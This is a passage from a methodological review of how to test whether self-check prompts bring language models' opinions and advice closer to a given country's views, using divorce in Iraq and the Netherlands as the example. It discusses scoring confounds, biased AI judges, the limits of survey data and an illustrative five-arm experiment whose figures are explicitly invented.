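Here pₖ is the model's original probability for option k, rₖ is the option's number on the scale and qₖ is the corrected probability. Software finds the β that restores the original average.

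Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1%, 81%, 16%, 1% and 1% to the five options on a scale, for an average of 2.2. Raising T from 1 to 2 spreads the answers out but also raises the average to 2.5. With the second factor, the probabilities become about 11%, 65%, 19%, 3% and 2%, which returns the average to 2.2 with roughly double the original variance.

The researchers chose T for each question from human answers to the other questions, and the corrected distributions came much closer to the human ones. However, this method repairs the output and needs access to the model's probabilities. It doesn't correct a wrong average, and it usually can't turn one peak into two, so it would not recover the opinions of a country split between 1 and 10.

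The simplest safeguard in a test of self-calibration is to report the full distribution of answers alongside the average. If the average moves closer to the human average while the distribution moves further from the human one, the self-check has made the model's answers less varied.

### Scores that reward the right words

Free-text answers have to be scored, and the scorer may respond to vocabulary. In *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (Abbo and Belpaeme, 2025), a 13-billion-parameter model continued 1,000 everyday conversations. The baseline prompt was to write a short response, and the other was to write one that "aligns with the value" of, for example, tradition or security. A separate classifier then judged whether the conversation expressed that value.

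For each of ten values, a reply scores 1 if it introduces or keeps the value, −1 if it loses it, and −0.5 if the value is absent throughout. Rescaled to 0–1, the average score rose from 0.57 to 0.83 when the prompt named the value. Self-direction rose most, from 0.39 to 0.85, and conformity least, from 0.44 to 0.54.

Abbo and Belpaeme conclude that naming a value steers the model's responses toward it. That may be right, but the score doesn't distinguish a change in the model's advice from a change in its vocabulary. A model told to align with tradition might write, "Out of respect for tradition, speak to your parents before you file for divorce." A classifier could count this as traditional, although the advice is still to divorce. The classifier was also fairly inaccurate, with an F1 score of 0.66 on its own test data.

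A control prompt could have the model mention tradition without changing its recommendation. If the score rose as much as it did with the self-calibration prompt, the classifier would be giving higher scores for the mention. Another option is to cut each reply down to its recommendation before scoring it. The judge that Rakshit and colleagues used to guide their rewriting can also give a higher score for the mention alone.

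Asking people which reply they prefer does not reliably show whether a self-check has improved cultural alignment, because people often choose for other reasons. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* examined the reasons people gave for preferring one chatbot reply to another in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the person's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual accuracy. A self-check could easily lead people to prefer a reply just by making it longer or clearer.

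### Skewed AI judges

When a capable model replaces a narrow classifier as the judge, its own tendencies can affect the scores. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared six AI judges, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, with five American and five Chinese raters. All of them rated 626 generated images of food, fashion and architecture from 1 to 5 in answer to evaluative questions. Raters within each national group largely agreed, but the American and Chinese ratings were slightly negatively correlated (−0.12).

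Overall, the AI judges were closer to the Chinese raters, with an average error of 1.03 points, than to the American raters, with an average error of 1.37. On images of Chinese subjects, the errors were 0.94 relative to the Chinese raters and 1.83 relative to the Americans. Someone who expected the usual Western default might conclude that the AI judges had overcome it.

Much of the judges' apparent lean towards Chinese views comes from how rarely they gave a 1 or a 2. The Chinese raters usually scored these images higher than the Americans did, so avoiding low scores brought the judges closer to the Chinese ratings. On 213 items that the Americans rated 2 or lower, the judges gave such low ratings only 10% to 24% of the time.

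Lee and colleagues argue that a cultural lean remains after prompts partly correct the models' leniency. But the prompts corrected it only a little. Even when told to judge as an American, the models gave low ratings to only 22% to 27% of the items that Americans disliked, so leniency could still explain some of the remaining lean. Showing the models five human ratings as examples slightly increased their errors against the American raters, regardless of which group had supplied the examples.

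The judges were scoring pictures, and they may behave differently when scoring advice about divorce. But a judge that rarely gives low scores would place restrictive advice too near the middle of a scale, which would understate a self-check's effect for Iraq. Disagreement between judges is another warning sign. Multi-Agent Cultural Debate used eight judges, and their scores differed widely.

Researchers can include replies whose position is obvious, such as advice never to divorce, to confirm that the judge uses the whole scale. They can also compare its ratings with those of human raters from each culture separately. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) does something similar for 23 open-weight judges. It records the probability each judge assigns to every point on a five-point scale, first without a demographic profile, and compares the result with each human group's ratings. This shows which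 group's ratings are closest to the judge's before it is given a profile. Researchers should also hide the country and the prompt from the judge.

### What a national average leaves out

All these controls assume that the human reference data are sound. *Aligned but Flattened* uses World Values Survey data from 2017 to 2020, which were about six to nine years old by late 2026. If opinion in a country has changed since the survey, a model with more recent information would score lower for matching current opinion.

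An average also combines people who differ. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* introduces Re³Culture, a dataset from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They completed standard values questionnaires and ranked the values that mattered in concrete situations. Groups defined by characteristics such as age, region or ethnicity differed almost as much within a country (0.306 on the study's measure) as the countries differed from one another (0.354). All four countries are Asian, so the gap between Iraq and the Netherlands, for example, would probably be larger.

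People's questionnaire answers only slightly predicted how they set priorities in a particular case. When two values mattered in a situation, the answers predicted which one the person ranked higher about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The true link may be stronger, because a language model had translated the values people named into the questionnaire's ten categories, and its mistakes would push the result toward 50%. Priorities also changed with the subject. On average, people ranked conformity above self-direction in matters of law and justice, but well below it in personal life choices.

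A model could therefore match the Iraqi average on divorce and still misjudge what most Iraqis would advise a friend with a violent husband.

The Re³Culture participants also gave both their own priorities and those they believed their community held. The two sets differed, and simulated respondents were usually closer to the perceived community view. A self-check that has the model consider what "most people in Iraq" think might therefore retrieve the public norm, while the World Values Survey records what individuals say they think themselves. If many people privately accept divorce but believe their neighbours do not, the check could make the model's rating too strict.

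Better references would include recent answers from several groups within the country. Researchers can also randomly split the respondents in half and measure how much the two halves' answers differ, since a model doesn't need to match the population more closely than the two halves match each other.

### A test with five arms

The design below is an illustration and does not come from any study. It tests whether a self-check moves a model's answers on divorce toward Iraqi opinion, and whether any shift is due to information the model has about Iraq.

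| Arm | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Default | Rates divorce from 1 to 10 |
| Neutral second look | Rates divorce, reconsiders without further guidance and gives a final rating |
| Country named | Rates divorce as an average person living in Iraq would |
| Country named, with self-check | Does the same, then compares its rating with the view most people in Iraq hold and revises it if needed |
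| Self-check against a wrong country | Follows the same steps with the Netherlands in place of Iraq |

Each arm also has an advice version, in which a woman writes that she has been unhappy in her marriage for years and is considering divorce, but her parents want her to stay. In the last three arms she mentions her country, and in the last two the model checks its draft against opinion there. Judges who can't see the country or the arm place the recommendation on the survey's scale and rate tone separately.

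Movement toward the target is the reduction in distance from the target's average:

movement = |default − target| − |answer − target|

A positive number means that the answer has come closer, and an answer that overshoots loses credit. To isolate the check, subtract the movement that comes from naming the country and from merely having a second attempt:

effect of the check = movement with check − movement with country named − movement after neutral second look

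This assumes that a second attempt has the same effect whether or not the prompt names a country. Adding a sixth arm that names the country and asks for a neutral second look would make this assumption unnecessary.

The raw survey averages are 3.8 for Iraq and 8.2 for the Netherlands. The model ratings in the next table are invented. Each cell gives the average survey rating, then the average position of the advice.

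| Arm | Real alignment | Compliance with any suggestion | New wording only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 7.0 / 7.0 | 7.0 / 7.0 | 7.0 / 7.0 |
| Neutral second look | 6.9 / 7.0 | 6.0 / 6.2 | 6.9 / 7.0 |
| Country named | 5.4 / 6.0 | 5.4 / 5.9 | 5.4 / 6.9 |
| Country named, with self-check | 4.2 / 4.9 | 4.2 / 5.0 | 4.2 / 6.9 |
| Self-check against a wrong country | 7.9 / 7.7 | 4.3 / 5.1 | 7.9 / 7.0 |

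In all three cases, the self-check lowers the survey rating from 7.0 to 4.2, which reduces its distance from Iraq's rating from 3.2 to 0.4. An experiment that compared only the default and the self-check would show the same improvement each time.

With real alignment, naming Iraq accounts for 1.6 of the 2.8 points of movement, a second attempt for 0.1, and the check for the remaining 1.1. The check against Dutch opinion raises the rating to 7.9, as it should, because the Dutch average is higher than the default. The advice follows the same pattern, and the check again contributes 1.1 points.

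With **compliance**, the model treats any request to reconsider as a hint that its answer was too permissive. The neutral second look alone moves the rating by a full point, so the check itself accounts for only 0.2. The Dutch check shows the compliance, since it lowers the rating to 4.3 when it should have raised it. Jordan would have been a poor choice for the wrong country if Jordanians rate divorce much as Iraqis do, because a model that knew both countries would also lower its rating.

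With **new wording only**, the survey ratings are identical to those for real alignment, because the model can report what Iraqis think. But its advice stays at 6.9, and the judges find a change only in tone, such as more sentences about the parents' feelings. A researcher who relied on the survey version would wrongly conclude that the substance of the advice had changed, whether or not it should have.

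A model could produce even the pattern expected of real alignment by applying a crude stereotype, such as "Iraqis are strict and the Dutch are permissive". The test therefore needs questions on which a country's average answer contradicts its stereotype, such as those on trust in institutions, where GPT-5.4 missed the high trust among Chinese respondents. It also needs to cover a range of subjects, because success on divorce is weak evidence of success on obedience or religion. Khan and colleagues found that grouping countries by one or two of Hofstede's cultural dimensions predicted their grouping on all six little better than chance, for people as well as models.

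The spread of answers also needs checking. Forty ratings of 4 and ten of 5 average 4.2, but they include no 1s, the rating that about a quarter of Iraqi respondents chose.

Chance can also produce an apparent gain. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 and each arm has 50 of them, the estimated effect of the check has a standard error of about 0.4, because it combines four averages. An effect of 1.1 would then be fairly convincing, unlike one of 0.2. More repeats would reduce this error, but not the error from an unlucky choice of wording, so each arm should use several wordings and both orders of the scale.

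With so many possible comparisons, researchers could easily find one that favours the check. Khan and colleagues recommend registering the analysis in advance, as is common in the social sciences. For this test, that would mean choosing the items, the wrong countries and the smallest effect that counts as success before seeing any answers. The plan should also include the Netherlands as a target. A check that brings the model closer to Iraq but pushes its Dutch answers down from 7.0 would be making the model more conservative regardless of which country the user names.
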